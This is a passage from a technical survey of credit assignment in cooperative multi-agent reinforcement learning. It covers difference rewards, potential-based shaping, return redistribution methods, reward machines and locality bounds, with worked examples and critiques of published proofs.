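The team reward R is itself factored. So is R(a, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ), where b is any quantity that depends on the teammates' actions but not on agent i's. To prove this, compare the two actions:

[R(a, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] − [R(a′, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] = R(a, a₋ᵢ) − R(a′, a₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term cancels, so the agent gains or loses exactly what the team does. This is stronger than the definition of factored, which requires only that the signs match, and the difference matters when teammates act at random. Suppose switching from a′ to a changes the team reward by +1 if a teammate turns left and by −2 if it turns right. A generated reward that changes by +10 and −2 is factored. But if the teammate turns each way half the time, the switch lowers the team reward by 0.5 on average while raising the agent's reward by 4. If the generated reward had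 been made by subtracting a term, it would have changed by +1 and −2, and the agent would have correctly chosen a′.

A difference reward subtracts from the team reward what the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action c, so it equals R(a, a₋ᵢ) − R(c, a₋ᵢ). If the default is to do nothing, this is the marginal contribution from the guarantee of half the optimum. Any other default also gives a factored reward. The aristocrat utility needs no default because it subtracts the average team reward over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy.

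The subtraction is meant to remove noise caused by teammates. Tumer and Wolpert tested it in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* with 100 measuring devices. Each device had its own fixed error and an agent that decided whether to include it in an average, and the team tried to bring the average error close to zero. Agents that learned from the team's result struggled in the 200 steps available. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and with 1,000 devices they outperformed a greedy search by a factor of up to twenty.

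A factored reward does not have to give a floor. Suppose two agents must lift a crate together, as before, but it is now worth 1. When both lift, each has a difference reward of 1, so the rewards add up to 2, twice what the team earns. Changing the subtracted term changes this sum but not the agents' preferences:

| | Both lift | Only one lifts | Neither lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
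| Sum of difference rewards, default is to idle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of difference rewards, default is to lift | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of aristocrat utilities, each agent lifts half the time | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the sum never exceeds the team reward, so the domination condition holds and the surrogate values give a lower bound on the team's value in this task. In every row, an agent gains by lifting if its teammate lifts and gains nothing if its teammate idles. In all three cases, the rewards are equally well aligned and the agents can get stuck with neither lifting.

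### Difference rewards over many steps

The cancellation above applies to a single joint action. Over several steps, an agent's action can also change the next state, which changes the term subtracted in that state. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In room A, the team earns 10 whatever the agent does. In room B, the team earns 1 if the agent works and 0 if it idles. With idling as the default action, the agent's difference reward is 0 in room A and at most 1 in room B. An agent that maximises the sum of its difference rewards therefore goes to room B and works there, so the team earns 1 instead of 10.

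Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) overlook this in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. Their method adds up an agent's aristocrat utilities from the current step to the end of the episode, then makes actions followed by high totals more likely. They argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, and conclude that the agents reach a local optimum of the team's value. But the proof treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, although most of that sum comes from later states, which the action can affect.

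In any given state, the aristocrat utility averages to zero over the agent's own choices, because it measures how far each choice departs from their average. The later terms therefore add nothing on average to the credit for an earlier action. Entering room A and entering room B would both receive an average credit of zero. The theorem holds if the agent's actions don't affect later states, but they do in most tasks for which designers use reinforcement learning.

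A sound alternative is for an agent to take the long-run team value of the joint action and subtract the average long-run value over its own alternatives, given the current state and its teammates' current actions. The agent's current action cannot change this average. Castellini and colleagues describe an earlier method, COMA, that does this, but it has to learn the long-run value of every joint action, which becomes difficult with more than a few agents. They worked with immediate rewards to avoid this difficulty.

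### Shaping rewards that cancel over time

Potential-based shaping deals with many steps directly. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one to states that look promising. It may come from a rule of thumb or a language model, and it need not be accurate. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

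Over three steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called telescoping. In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that Φ is bounded. For every policy π, then,

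shaped value of π = V(π) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so the best policies stay the best. If no potential is negative, the shaped value also never exceeds the true value from any state, even when some shaped rewards are negative or break the domination condition. Suppose a route takes two steps and earns 0 and then 1, so its true value is 0.9 with γ = 0.9. Let the potentials be 0.5 at the start, 2 halfway and 0 at the end. The shaped rewards are 0 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is higher than the team reward of 0 for that step, and 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is negative. The shaped value is 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4, which is the true value minus the starting potential.

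In a team whose members each receive the shaped team reward, each agent's value is such a floor, though their unweighted sum usually isn't.

### What happens when an episode ends

An episode that ends after T steps leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return, and this term can differ between policies. Suppose an agent can leave through exit A, which earns 1, or exit B, which earns nothing. If exit A has a potential of 0 and exit B a potential of 2, shaping with γ = 0.9 adds 1.8 for choosing exit B. The agent now prefers the worse exit, because exit B yields 1.8 and exit A only 1.

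Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes the leftover term. Alternatively, as with an added constant, the designer can keep adding the shaping reward forever after exit B. Each further step adds 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Discounted to the start, these additions total −1.8, which cancels the bonus. Ending an episode at a time limit raises the same problem. If the task really ends there, the last shaping reward should be −Φ(s), with no term for the next state.

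### Shaping preserves equilibria but does not choose between them

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the guarantee to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes agent i's value by −Φᵢ(s₀), where Φᵢ is its own potential, whichever policy it follows. A change of policy therefore raises its value with shaping exactly when it does so without shaping. This holds for every agent, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same, even if the agents have different potentials or only some of them receive shaping.

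Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) restate the converse in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which is that any state-based addition that isn't potential-based may change the equilibria in some task. Such an addition may still be harmless in a particular task, but a designer who doesn't know the task's rewards and transitions in advance can't be sure that it is.

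As in the Stag Hunt, preserving the equilibria also preserves the poor ones. In a standard test called the climbing game, two agents each pick one of three actions once and both receive the team payoff:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is worth 11, but the outcome worth 7 is also an equilibrium. If only agent 1 changes its action, the payoff falls to −30 or 0. If only agent 2 does, it falls to −30 or 6. Learning tends to lead to this equilibrium. Early on, when each agent's teammate acts more or less at random, action C has the highest average payoff for both agents, about 1.7 for agent 1 and 3.7 for agent 2, so both pick C and earn 5. Agent 1 then finds that switching to B earns 6. After that switch, agent 2 finds that B earns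 7, and neither agent can improve the payoff alone.

Shaping doesn't help because it subtracts the same starting potential from all nine payoffs. Difference rewards don't help either, because they don't change the order of each agent's average payoffs.

In longer tasks, shaping can influence which equilibrium the agents reach, because it affects what they explore. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial value estimates, if the agent chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state. The potential therefore acts as the agent's initial guess about which states are good. A single agent can eventually correct a bad guess under the usual conditions for Q-learning, but in a team the guess may affect what the other agents learn before the agent corrects it.

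In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, agent 1 first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. After the risky choice, the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, Q-learners settled on the optimal behaviour about 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. With the second potential, the agents settled on the safe option rather than mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when given a bonus that was not potential-based, which included 30 for reaching the mismatched state.

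### Dividing the team's return

Some tasks provide a reward only when an episode ends, such as a score or a win. Instead of designing a potential, researchers often train a model to divide this reward among the agents and time steps. The division is return-equivalent if the pieces add up to the team's return, meaning its total reward over the episode:

Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ = R(τ).

Here rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's generated reward at step t, and R(τ) is the return of episode τ. Without discounting, maximising the sum of the agents' surrogate values is then the same as maximising the team's value, just as it is when fractions of credit add up to 1.

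With discounting, the timing of the pieces matters too. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 after 20 steps is worth about 1.2 at the start. If the model moves half of it to the first step, the total is worth 5.6. A model that does this for some plans and not for others can change which plan looks best.

The equality also depends on the model's accuracy. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the sum of the predicted pieces and the actual return, but some error remains. Suppose one plan returns 10 and another 9, but their predicted pieces add up to 8 and 11. Agents that maximise the predicted total then choose the worse plan. This can happen even if the average error on recorded episodes is low, since agents that keep learning may reach situations that are rare in those episodes.

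Rescaling the agents' generated rewards to add up to the actual return does not ensure that the team's best plan also gives each agent its highest reward. Suppose plan X returns 10, and the model assigns 5 to each of two agents. Plan Y returns 9, and the model assigns 8 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. The rewards add up correctly under both plans, but agent 1 receives more under Y, which is worse for the team.

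### Can redistribution be turned into shaping?

In *TAR2*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) set out to guarantee that redistribution preserves the best policies. Their method, Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution (TAR²), uses a neural network to assign each time step a fraction of the final return and each agent a fraction of that step's amount. If the return is 10, a step's fraction is 0.3 and an agent's fraction is 0.5, the agent receives 1.5 for that step. The fractions add up to 1 across time steps and across agents within each step, so the division is return-equivalent however inaccurate the network is. They prove their theorem for a version in which each agent receives these amounts in addition to the original team reward.

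The proof assumes γ = 1 and defines an agent's potential as everything it has been allotted so far in the episode. The next allotment is then the increase in this potential, which looks like the shaping formula. But the shaping theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a potential that depends only on the state and is zero at the end of the episode. This one depends on the return of the whole episode, which can differ between episodes that pass through the same state, and at the end it equals the agent's entire share of the return.

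Of the two plans above, agent 1 still prefers the worse one when the team reward is included, because it receives 10 + 5 = 15 under plan X and 9 + 8 = 17 under plan Y. The agents' combined total ranks the plans correctly, at 30 for X and 27 for Y, because it is always three times the return. TAR² therefore preserves the best joint policies if the agents maximise their total together, or if each agent's share of the return is the same in every episode. The proof of a second claim, that redistribution leaves the direction of each agent's learning unchanged, also requires constant shares.

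TAR² nevertheless worked well in tests. Kapoor and colleagues used three tasks from Google Research Football and three battles from SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark, and withheld all rewards until the end of each episode. In all six tasks, agents trained with TAR² earned more reward than agents trained with four other ways of dividing the return, including equal shares and STAS, a method that also estimates each agent's contribution. In football, they matched or outperformed agents that received the usual rewards throughout the episode. Kapoor and colleagues did not report win rates.

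They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the rescaling to the actual return, learning became unstable and the final policies were worse. Performance also dropped considerably when the network was not given information about how the episode ended. This is a problem for the theory, because a potential based on the current state cannot contain that information.

### When teammates act in sequence

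In some teams, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer that are all language models, agents act one after another and see what earlier agents did. An agent can then influence its teammates' later actions within a single round, so a reward calculated with those actions held fixed can mislead it.

Suppose agent 1 chooses left or right, each half the time, and agent 2 sees the choice and copies it. The team earns 10 if both choose left and 15 if both choose right. It would earn 9 if agent 1 chose left and agent 2 chose right, and 0 if agent 1 chose right and agent 2 chose left. Copying is always agent 2's best reply, so agent 1 should choose right. The ordinary aristocrat utility holds agent 2's action fixed, which gives agent 1 a reward of 10 − (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for left and 15 − (9 + 15)/2 = 3 for right. These rewards are factored, but agent 1 earns more by choosing left because the utility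 doesn't account for agent 2's reaction.

*COSAC* corrects this with its Sequential Aristocrat Utility, which is the team reward minus the team reward expected after the earlier agents have acted but before the agent chooses. In the example, the expected reward is 12.5, so agent 1 receives −2.5 for left and 2.5 for right. This credit includes the agent's effect on later agents, and the agent still doesn't control the subtracted term.

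Computing these averages exactly would require many trial runs, so the method estimates them. It fits a simple formula for the team reward, usually with one term per agent and action, to a batch of completed runs. For each agent, it then samples how later agents would respond to different choices and uses the formula to estimate the resulting rewards, with no further calls to the real reward function. It updates the agents from first to last, so when it updates an agent, the later agents still follow the policies that produced the batch.

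The exact utility preserves the ranking of an agent's actions, but the estimate does so only if the formula is accurate enough. *COSAC* proves a bound on the error in an agent's credit that depends on the error in the fitted reward and is zero when the fit is exact. Accuracy mattered in a test where two agents earn 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even and lose 1 otherwise, a reward that no sum of separate terms for each agent can represent. With only separate terms, *COSAC* learned more slowly than a baseline that gave every agent the same credit, but adding terms for pairs of actions made it faster than the baseline.

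| Test | Measure | Same credit for all | *COSAC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices, 2 agents | Average shortfall (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Simulated choices, 10 agents | Average shortfall | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Odd or even, separate terms | Average shortfall | 0.104 | 0.144 |
| Odd or even, terms for pairs | Average shortfall | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Science questions, reward for agreeing on the right answer | Final reward | 0.838 | 0.910 |
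| Science questions, reward for individual answers | Final reward | 0.922 | 0.903 |
| Programming | Average reward during training | 0.867 | 0.948 |

The science test used ten questions and a team of four small language models. In the programming test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten tasks, with three training runs each. *COSAC* reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, but one task accounted for 81% of that reduction. Without that task, the reduction was 24%, and in 22 of the 30 runs both methods reached the same final reward. *COSAC* mainly helped teams learn faster, most clearly when the team was large or success depended on agreement.

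### Learning a reward from its effect on the team

Two earlier methods, LIIR and LIGS, learn additional rewards to try to raise the team's return. In *LIIR* (2019), Du, Han and colleagues give each agent the team reward plus a learned individual reward, and each agent updates its policy to increase the combined reward. LIIR then adjusts the individual rewards to make these policy updates better at increasing the team reward alone. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) had used the same two-level scheme for a single agent.

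The upper level has the correct objective, but a policy that is best for an agent's mixture of team and individual rewards is not necessarily best for the team. The individual rewards don't necessarily cancel over time or preserve the ranking of an agent's actions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that combining these rewards can change what agents learn to pursue and lead them away from the intended team outcome. LIIR performed well on some tasks, but according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods often outperform it.

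Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021) designed their method, *LIGS*, so that the added rewards cancel out over time. An additional learner, the Generator, chooses a number θₜ at each step and adds θₜ − θₜ₋₁/γ to the agents' reward. Over T steps, the discounted additions telescope to γᵀθ_T, which vanishes in a task that never ends. The Generator can also switch the additions off where they are not useful, as long as it first sets its number back to zero. Each joint policy keeps its true value whatever the Generator does, so the best joint policies remain the best.

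Mguni and colleagues go further and state that any stable point of the system solves the team's original problem. The climbing game is a counterexample if "solves" means finding the best joint policy. When the agents play it repeatedly, the added rewards still cancel, and neither agent gains by leaving the outcome worth 7 on its own. Their convergence proof covers only value estimates that are linear in fixed features, but their experiments used neural networks.

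In those experiments, LIGS had higher median win rates than five other methods, including LIIR, in all five StarCraft battles, with three training runs per method. In a simpler task, two agents had to collect an apple together and received a penalty if only one tried. The Generator learned to add rewards near the apple only when both agents were within two cells of it, which encouraged them to arrive at the same time.

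## What follows for the team when each agent does well on its own part?

In many team tasks, each agent has a part that it either completes or doesn't. If completing all the parts completes the task, and every agent usually completes its own, an inequality from probability theory limits how often the team can fail. Other tasks have no such clear parts, but agents affect each other only when close together. The loss from planning for each group of neighbours separately then shrinks as the agents see farther.

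### Splitting a task with reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. Its states are the stages of the task, and events in the environment move it from one stage to the next. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the reward machines for teams give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other step.

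The main example has three agents on a grid. Agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red region blocks its way. A yellow region blocks agent 2, and a green region blocks agent 3. Pressing a button opens the region of the same colour. Agent 1 presses the yellow button so that agent 2 can reach and press the green one, which lets agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 must then stand on the red button together so that agent 1 can walk to the goal.

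The designer builds one agent's machine from the team's machine by listing the events that the agent needs to know about and merging any stages separated only by other events. Neary and colleagues call this a projection. Agent 1's list contains the yellow button, the red button and the goal. Everything that agents 2 and 3 do between the two buttons becomes a single stage, so agent 1's part is to press yellow, wait for red and go to the goal. Agent 2's list doesn't include the goal, so its part ends when the red button goes down.

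A badly chosen list can lose some of the task. Without the yellow button on its list, agent 1 would have no reason to press it, and agent 2 could never set off. Neary and colleagues prove that the team completes its task exactly when every agent completes its part, under three conditions:

- The agents' machines, running side by side, allow the same sequences of events as the team's machine and finish at the same points. The technical term is that the team's machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition of the parts. An algorithm can check this, and if the check fails, the designer can add events to the lists.
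- Each agent can tell from its own state and its machine's current stage whether an event on its list might be happening, with at most one such event per step. The event really happens exactly when every agent that has it on its list detects it.
- Agents confirm shared events with each other before their machines advance.

The theorem also states that if the team has not completed its task, no agent has completed its part. The buttons task is a counterexample, because agent 2 finishes its part before agent 1 reaches the goal. The proof doesn't establish this claim, and the bounds on team success don't depend on it.

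### From individual success to team success

Without discounting, agent i's surrogate value Vᵢ is the probability that it completes its part, and the team's value V is the probability that all N agents do. The team fails only if at least one agent fails. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is N − (V₁ + … + V_N). The team also can't succeed more often than its least successful agent. Therefore

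max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N).

These are the Fréchet inequalities for the probability that several events all happen.

| Agents | Success of each agent | Guaranteed team success | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.999 |

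The bounds hold however the failures are correlated. If several agents fail in the same episode, the sum of failure probabilities counts that episode several times, so it overstates the team's failure rate. In the worst case, no two failures coincide. If three agents each fail in a different tenth of the episodes, all three succeed in 70% of episodes, and with ten such agents, at least one fails in every episode. If all the agents fail in the same tenth, the team succeeds 90% of the time. A designer who knows only the individual probabilities can't improve on either bound.

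Knowing the task can narrow the range of possible team success probabilities. In the buttons task, agent 1 can finish only after the red button goes down, and by then agents 2 and 3 have finished, so the team's success probability equals agent 1's, V₁. If agent 1 succeeds 90% of the time and the others 95%, the team succeeds 90% of the time, while the general bound guarantees only 80%.

The lower bound on the team's value also limits how far that value can fall below the best possible. No team can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if three agents each succeed at their own part with probability 0.9, the team's value is at most 0.3 below the best possible.

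Subtracting N − 1 is valid only if no agent's total reward exceeds 1. Suppose two agents each receive 10 for completing their parts, and the team receives 10 if both succeed. If each agent succeeds half the time but never in the same episode, their values are 5 and 5, so the formula gives a guarantee of 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, but the team's actual value is 0. Dividing all the rewards by 10 gives the correct guarantee, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

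With discounting, a value depends on when an agent finishes as well as whether it does, so it is no longer a probability and the proof doesn't apply. The inequality still holds if a finished part stays finished, because the team's discounted reward in every episode is then the smallest of the agents' discounted rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1. But the guarantee becomes very weak. With γ = 0.9, three agents that always finish after ten steps have values of 0.35 each. These add up to about 1.05, which is less than the 2 to be subtracted, so the formula guarantees nothing even though the team always succeeds.

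The individual probabilities also have to describe the agents acting together. Neary and colleagues train each agent alone, and whenever it detects a shared event, the program simulates its teammates' confirmation with probability 0.3. In training, confirmation therefore always comes eventually, but a real teammate may never arrive. A 99% success rate in isolation is as poor a guide to the team's performance as a separately optimal value. A designer who runs the whole team to measure the individual rates could measure the team's success rate directly. The bound is more useful when the designer can limit an agent's failure rate in the team some other way, such as with a proof about that agent's controller.

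Training each agent alone worked well in the experiments, which used a 10 × 10 grid and ten runs per task. In one task, two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals. The method learned this more than ten times faster than a central learner controlling both agents, though a hierarchical method, in which each agent chooses among ready-made subtasks, did slightly better. With ten agents, the method succeeded and the others didn't learn the task in the time allowed. In the buttons task, its team finished about 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical method's. Neary and colleagues couldn't test the central learner there, because a policy table for three agents would need about two billion entries. They measured the time to completion and trained with γ = 0.9, so the results don't test the bounds.

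In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) generate the team's machine automatically, so a designer doesn't have to write it. They start with a simplified model of the environment and a logical formula for the goal. A model checking program finds a joint strategy that achieves the goal in the simplified model, and this strategy determines the machines for the team and for each agent. The agents' machines fit the team's machine by construction, so the bisimilarity check is unnecessary. However, the agents must be able to carry out every step of the simplified model in the real environment, and the model checker stops at the first strategy that works, which may not be the fastest. On three benchmarks from earlier papers, agents learned at least as quickly as with those papers' machines. A fourth test applied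 the method to a task with continuous states and actions.

Varricchione and colleagues also cover tasks in which the team must keep a condition true and gets a reward of −1 for breaking it. They prove that the team's failure probability is at least the largest individual failure probability and at most the sum of the individual ones. If three agents' machines each record a failure 5% of the time, the bounds are 5% and 15%. The true figure is exactly 5%, because the method assumes that every agent can observe any violation, so all the machines record the same failures.

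### How far do agents need to see?

*Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) studies teams without separate pass-or-fail parts. Each agent has a location and moves at most one unit per step, and its movements don't depend on the other agents. It earns its own rewards, plus rewards or penalties that depend on any other agent within distance R. Two agents can see each other and coordinate if they are within a larger distance S, or if a chain of agents connects them with each link no longer than S.

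The extra distance gives the agents time to prepare. Two agents in different groups are more than S apart. Each can move one unit per step, so after t steps they are still more than S − 2t apart. They therefore can't affect each other's rewards for the next

c = ⌊(S − R)/2⌋

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. During that time, the team reward is exactly the sum of what the groups earn separately.

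Each group can use this by planning c steps ahead as though the other groups didn't exist, taking the first action of the plan and then planning again. Let r be the largest absolute value of the team reward at any step. Everything beyond the planned steps is worth at most γ^(c+1) · r/(1 − γ) in absolute value, and DeWeese and Qu prove that the team's total loss compared with the best joint policy is at most twice that:

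loss ≤ 2γ^(c+1) · r/(1 − γ).

Alternatively, each group can follow the policy that would be best in the long run if no other agents existed, and switch policies when the groups change. The bound for this method is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). No method that uses only what each group currently sees can do much better in every task, because in some tasks even the best such policy loses at least ½γ^(c+2) · r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the bounds are as follows.

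| Steps before groups can interact (c) | Most that replanning can lose | Most that long-run group policies can lose | Unavoidable loss in the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 62.8 | 1.41 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Values here lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20, and a bound of 62.8 guarantees nothing. Every two additional units of sight multiply the bounds by γ. DeWeese and Qu summarise the loss as of order γ^S, but their upper and lower bounds show that the exponent should be S/2.

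This bound applies to the team's actual value, unlike the distance-based loss term in the theorem behind Collaborative Q-learning. It also allows negative rewards, so a designer can discourage collisions with a penalty, but a large penalty raises r and makes the bound much weaker. In one simulation, two agents approached a target from opposite sides, each receiving 100 for reaching it and a penalty of 500 for coming within 20 units of the other. The best joint policy was worth 8.85. Long-run group policies earned 6.74 when the agents could see 25 units, 8.26 at 35 and the full 8.85 at 45. Even at 45 units, the bound allows a loss of more than 25,000.

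An agent that can't see far can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose there are three cells in a row, and agents can see only one cell away. Staying in the left cell earns 100 per step, staying in the right cell earns 10, and sharing a cell brings a large penalty. One agent is already in the left cell. The agent in the right cell can't see it, so it heads left. From the middle cell it sees that the left cell is taken and turns back. Once back, it can no longer see its teammate and has no memory of it, so it heads left again. DeWeese and Qu call this "penalty jittering" and suggest giving agents a memory of which other agents they have seen.

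A third method plans as though agents that lose sight of each other will never interact again. It was worse at avoiding penalties and earned −5.38 in the target simulation when agents could see 25 units away. It did better in a task that rewarded two agents for staying close but offered each a bonus for leaving. The best joint policy was to collect the bonuses and meet again, which was worth 497. Long-run group policies earned 234 because the agents separated and didn't rejoin, while the third method kept them together and earned 400.

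### Learning from neighbours' rewards

These planning methods assume that the agents know how the environment works. Learning methods can also exploit local rewards, but their guarantees vary widely.

*Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) proposes Local Multi-Agent Q-learning (LOMAQ) for teams with a fixed, known graph of which agents affect each other. The team reward must be a sum of local rewards. LOMAQ divides the agents into groups and gives each agent a utility, which scores each of its actions in its own state. The main assumption is that raising any agent's utility never lowers the value of any group. Under this assumption, if every agent picks its highest-scoring action, their combined actions are best for all the groups at once, and so for the team.

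The assumption rules out conflicts between groups. If two agents need the same tool, taking it raises one agent's value and lowers the other's, so the assumption fails when each agent is its own group. Putting the whole team into one group requires only that the total never falls when a utility rises, as in QMIX, but the learner gives up the more detailed feedback. For a simplified problem where actions have no lasting consequences, Zohar and colleagues prove that, with this feedback, n agents with K actions each have a bound on the reward lost during learning that grows with √(nK) instead of √(Kⁿ). For ten agents with five actions each, these factors are about 7 and 3,125.

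Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ with 15 agents on two tasks, covering landmarks and balancing poles on carts joined by springs. LOMAQ learned faster and earned more reward than the other methods on both tasks. Agents that each maximised only their own local reward also learned quickly, but settled on a worse joint policy.

When only the team reward is available, LOMAQ can train a network to split it into local rewards. In one case, the team received a reward of 1 for a landmark even when two agents stood on it, but a network with a separate term for each agent predicted a total of 2. This violates the domination condition, so values computed from such rewards may not be a lower bound on the team's value. Adding a term that depends on both agents let the network predict the reward correctly.

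*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a fixed, known graph and a team reward that is the average of local rewards. Its diffusion value function spreads each reward over the agents that could have influenced it. For each step back in time, the method divides a reward equally among the agents with a direct influence on where it arose, and discounts it by γ. Because no reward is lost or counted twice, the agents' diffusion values average exactly to the team's value. A policy change that raises one agent's diffusion value without lowering any other agent's must therefore raise the team's value.

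An agent can raise its own diffusion value and still harm the team. Suppose three agents stand in a line and each influences itself and its neighbours. Agent 1 can take an action that raises its own local reward by 1 and lowers agent 2's by 1.2, so the total falls by 0.2. Two agents influence agent 1's reward and three influence agent 2's. Ignoring discounting, agent 1's diffusion value changes by 1/2 − 1.2/3 = +0.1, so it prefers the harmful action. The paper notes that its method doesn't guarantee the best joint policy.

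It is safer to leave out the rewards that an agent cannot yet have influenced. Influence travels at most one link of the graph per step, so rewards farther away don't depend on the agent's policy. Dropping them doesn't change the direction in which the agent should adjust its policy. In the example, agent 1 would count 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and refuse. But the number of rewards within reach can grow exponentially over time, which makes the estimates noisy.

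The diffusion method did best in practice despite its weaker guarantee. In a firefighting task, it reduced the average fire level to 2.64, compared with 2.71 for agents trained on their immediate neighbours' rewards, 2.96 for agents trained on their own rewards and 2.98 for agents trained on the team's. Across the paper's tasks, which included graphs with thousands of agents, it improved average reward by up to 11%.

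Le and Ta also leave out rewards that an agent cannot yet have influenced, but let the graph change as the agents move. With the correct graph, the expected learning signal is exactly the same as with the team's total reward. Under further technical conditions, learning reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one, as in the Stag Hunt.

If the graph is only approximately right, the error in the learning signal is at most proportional to γε/(1 − γ)², where ε measures how far the environment's true transition probabilities are from those of some environment that the approximate graph describes correctly. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so even small errors in the graph could matter.

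Le and Ta also learn the graph from data. One network predicts an agent's action from that agent's state alone, and a second also uses a teammate's state before and after the action. If the second network's prediction is clearly more certain, the action probably affected the teammate, and the method links the two agents in the graph. On six versions of a food-gathering task, agents that learned independently scored 0.89 with the learned graph, 0.66 with local rewards and 0.68 with the team's reward. With another learning algorithm, the scores were 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77.

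The learned graph brought no improvement in SMAClite battles. The graph relies on agents being able to identify from their own local states which other agents can affect them, and it misses influences that come from a teammate's state instead of its action, such as a stationary robot blocking a corridor.

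## Can agents raise a floor under the team's return one update at a time?

The floors discussed so far compare generated rewards with the team reward under one joint policy. Another kind of lower bound applies to the change in the team's return when the agents switch from one joint policy to another. It limits how much the team can lose or, if it is above zero, guarantees that the team improves, and nobody needs to know the attainable total. This is difficult because agents usually change their policies separately, each knowing little about what the others are about to do.

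### Gain minus a penalty for moving

The advantage of an action in a given state is the extra value from taking it once and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The advantages in any state average to zero over the old policy's choices. A new policy that chooses actions with positive advantages more often can therefore appear better without being better, because it can lead to different states, where the old averages no longer apply.

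The surrogate gain L does not account for this problem, because it adds up the discounted advantages of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The resulting error is small if the two policies are similar. The usual measure of how much they differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For action probabilities p under the old policy and q under the new one, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all actions. If an agent has two actions and raises the probability of one from 50% to 51%, the KL divergence is 0.0002. Raising it to 60% gives 0.02, so a change ten times as large has about a hundred times the divergence.

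Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that for any old policy π and new policy π′,

V(π′) − V(π) ≥ L(π′) − C · D,

where D is the largest KL divergence in any state, C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)², and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of this bound to train language-model agents. Keeping the old policy makes both terms zero. For small changes, the gain grows in proportion to the change and the penalty with its square, so a small enough step in a good direction lifts the bound above zero.

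The guarantee is sound, but it allows only tiny updates. Suppose an agent chooses between the same two actions at every step, with a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. It picks each with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Raising the probability of the right action by δ gives a surrogate gain of 10δ and a penalty of about 360δ². The bound is highest at δ = 0.014, where it guarantees an improvement of 0.07. The true improvement from that change is 0.14, whereas always choosing the right action would raise the return by 5.

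### When several agents move

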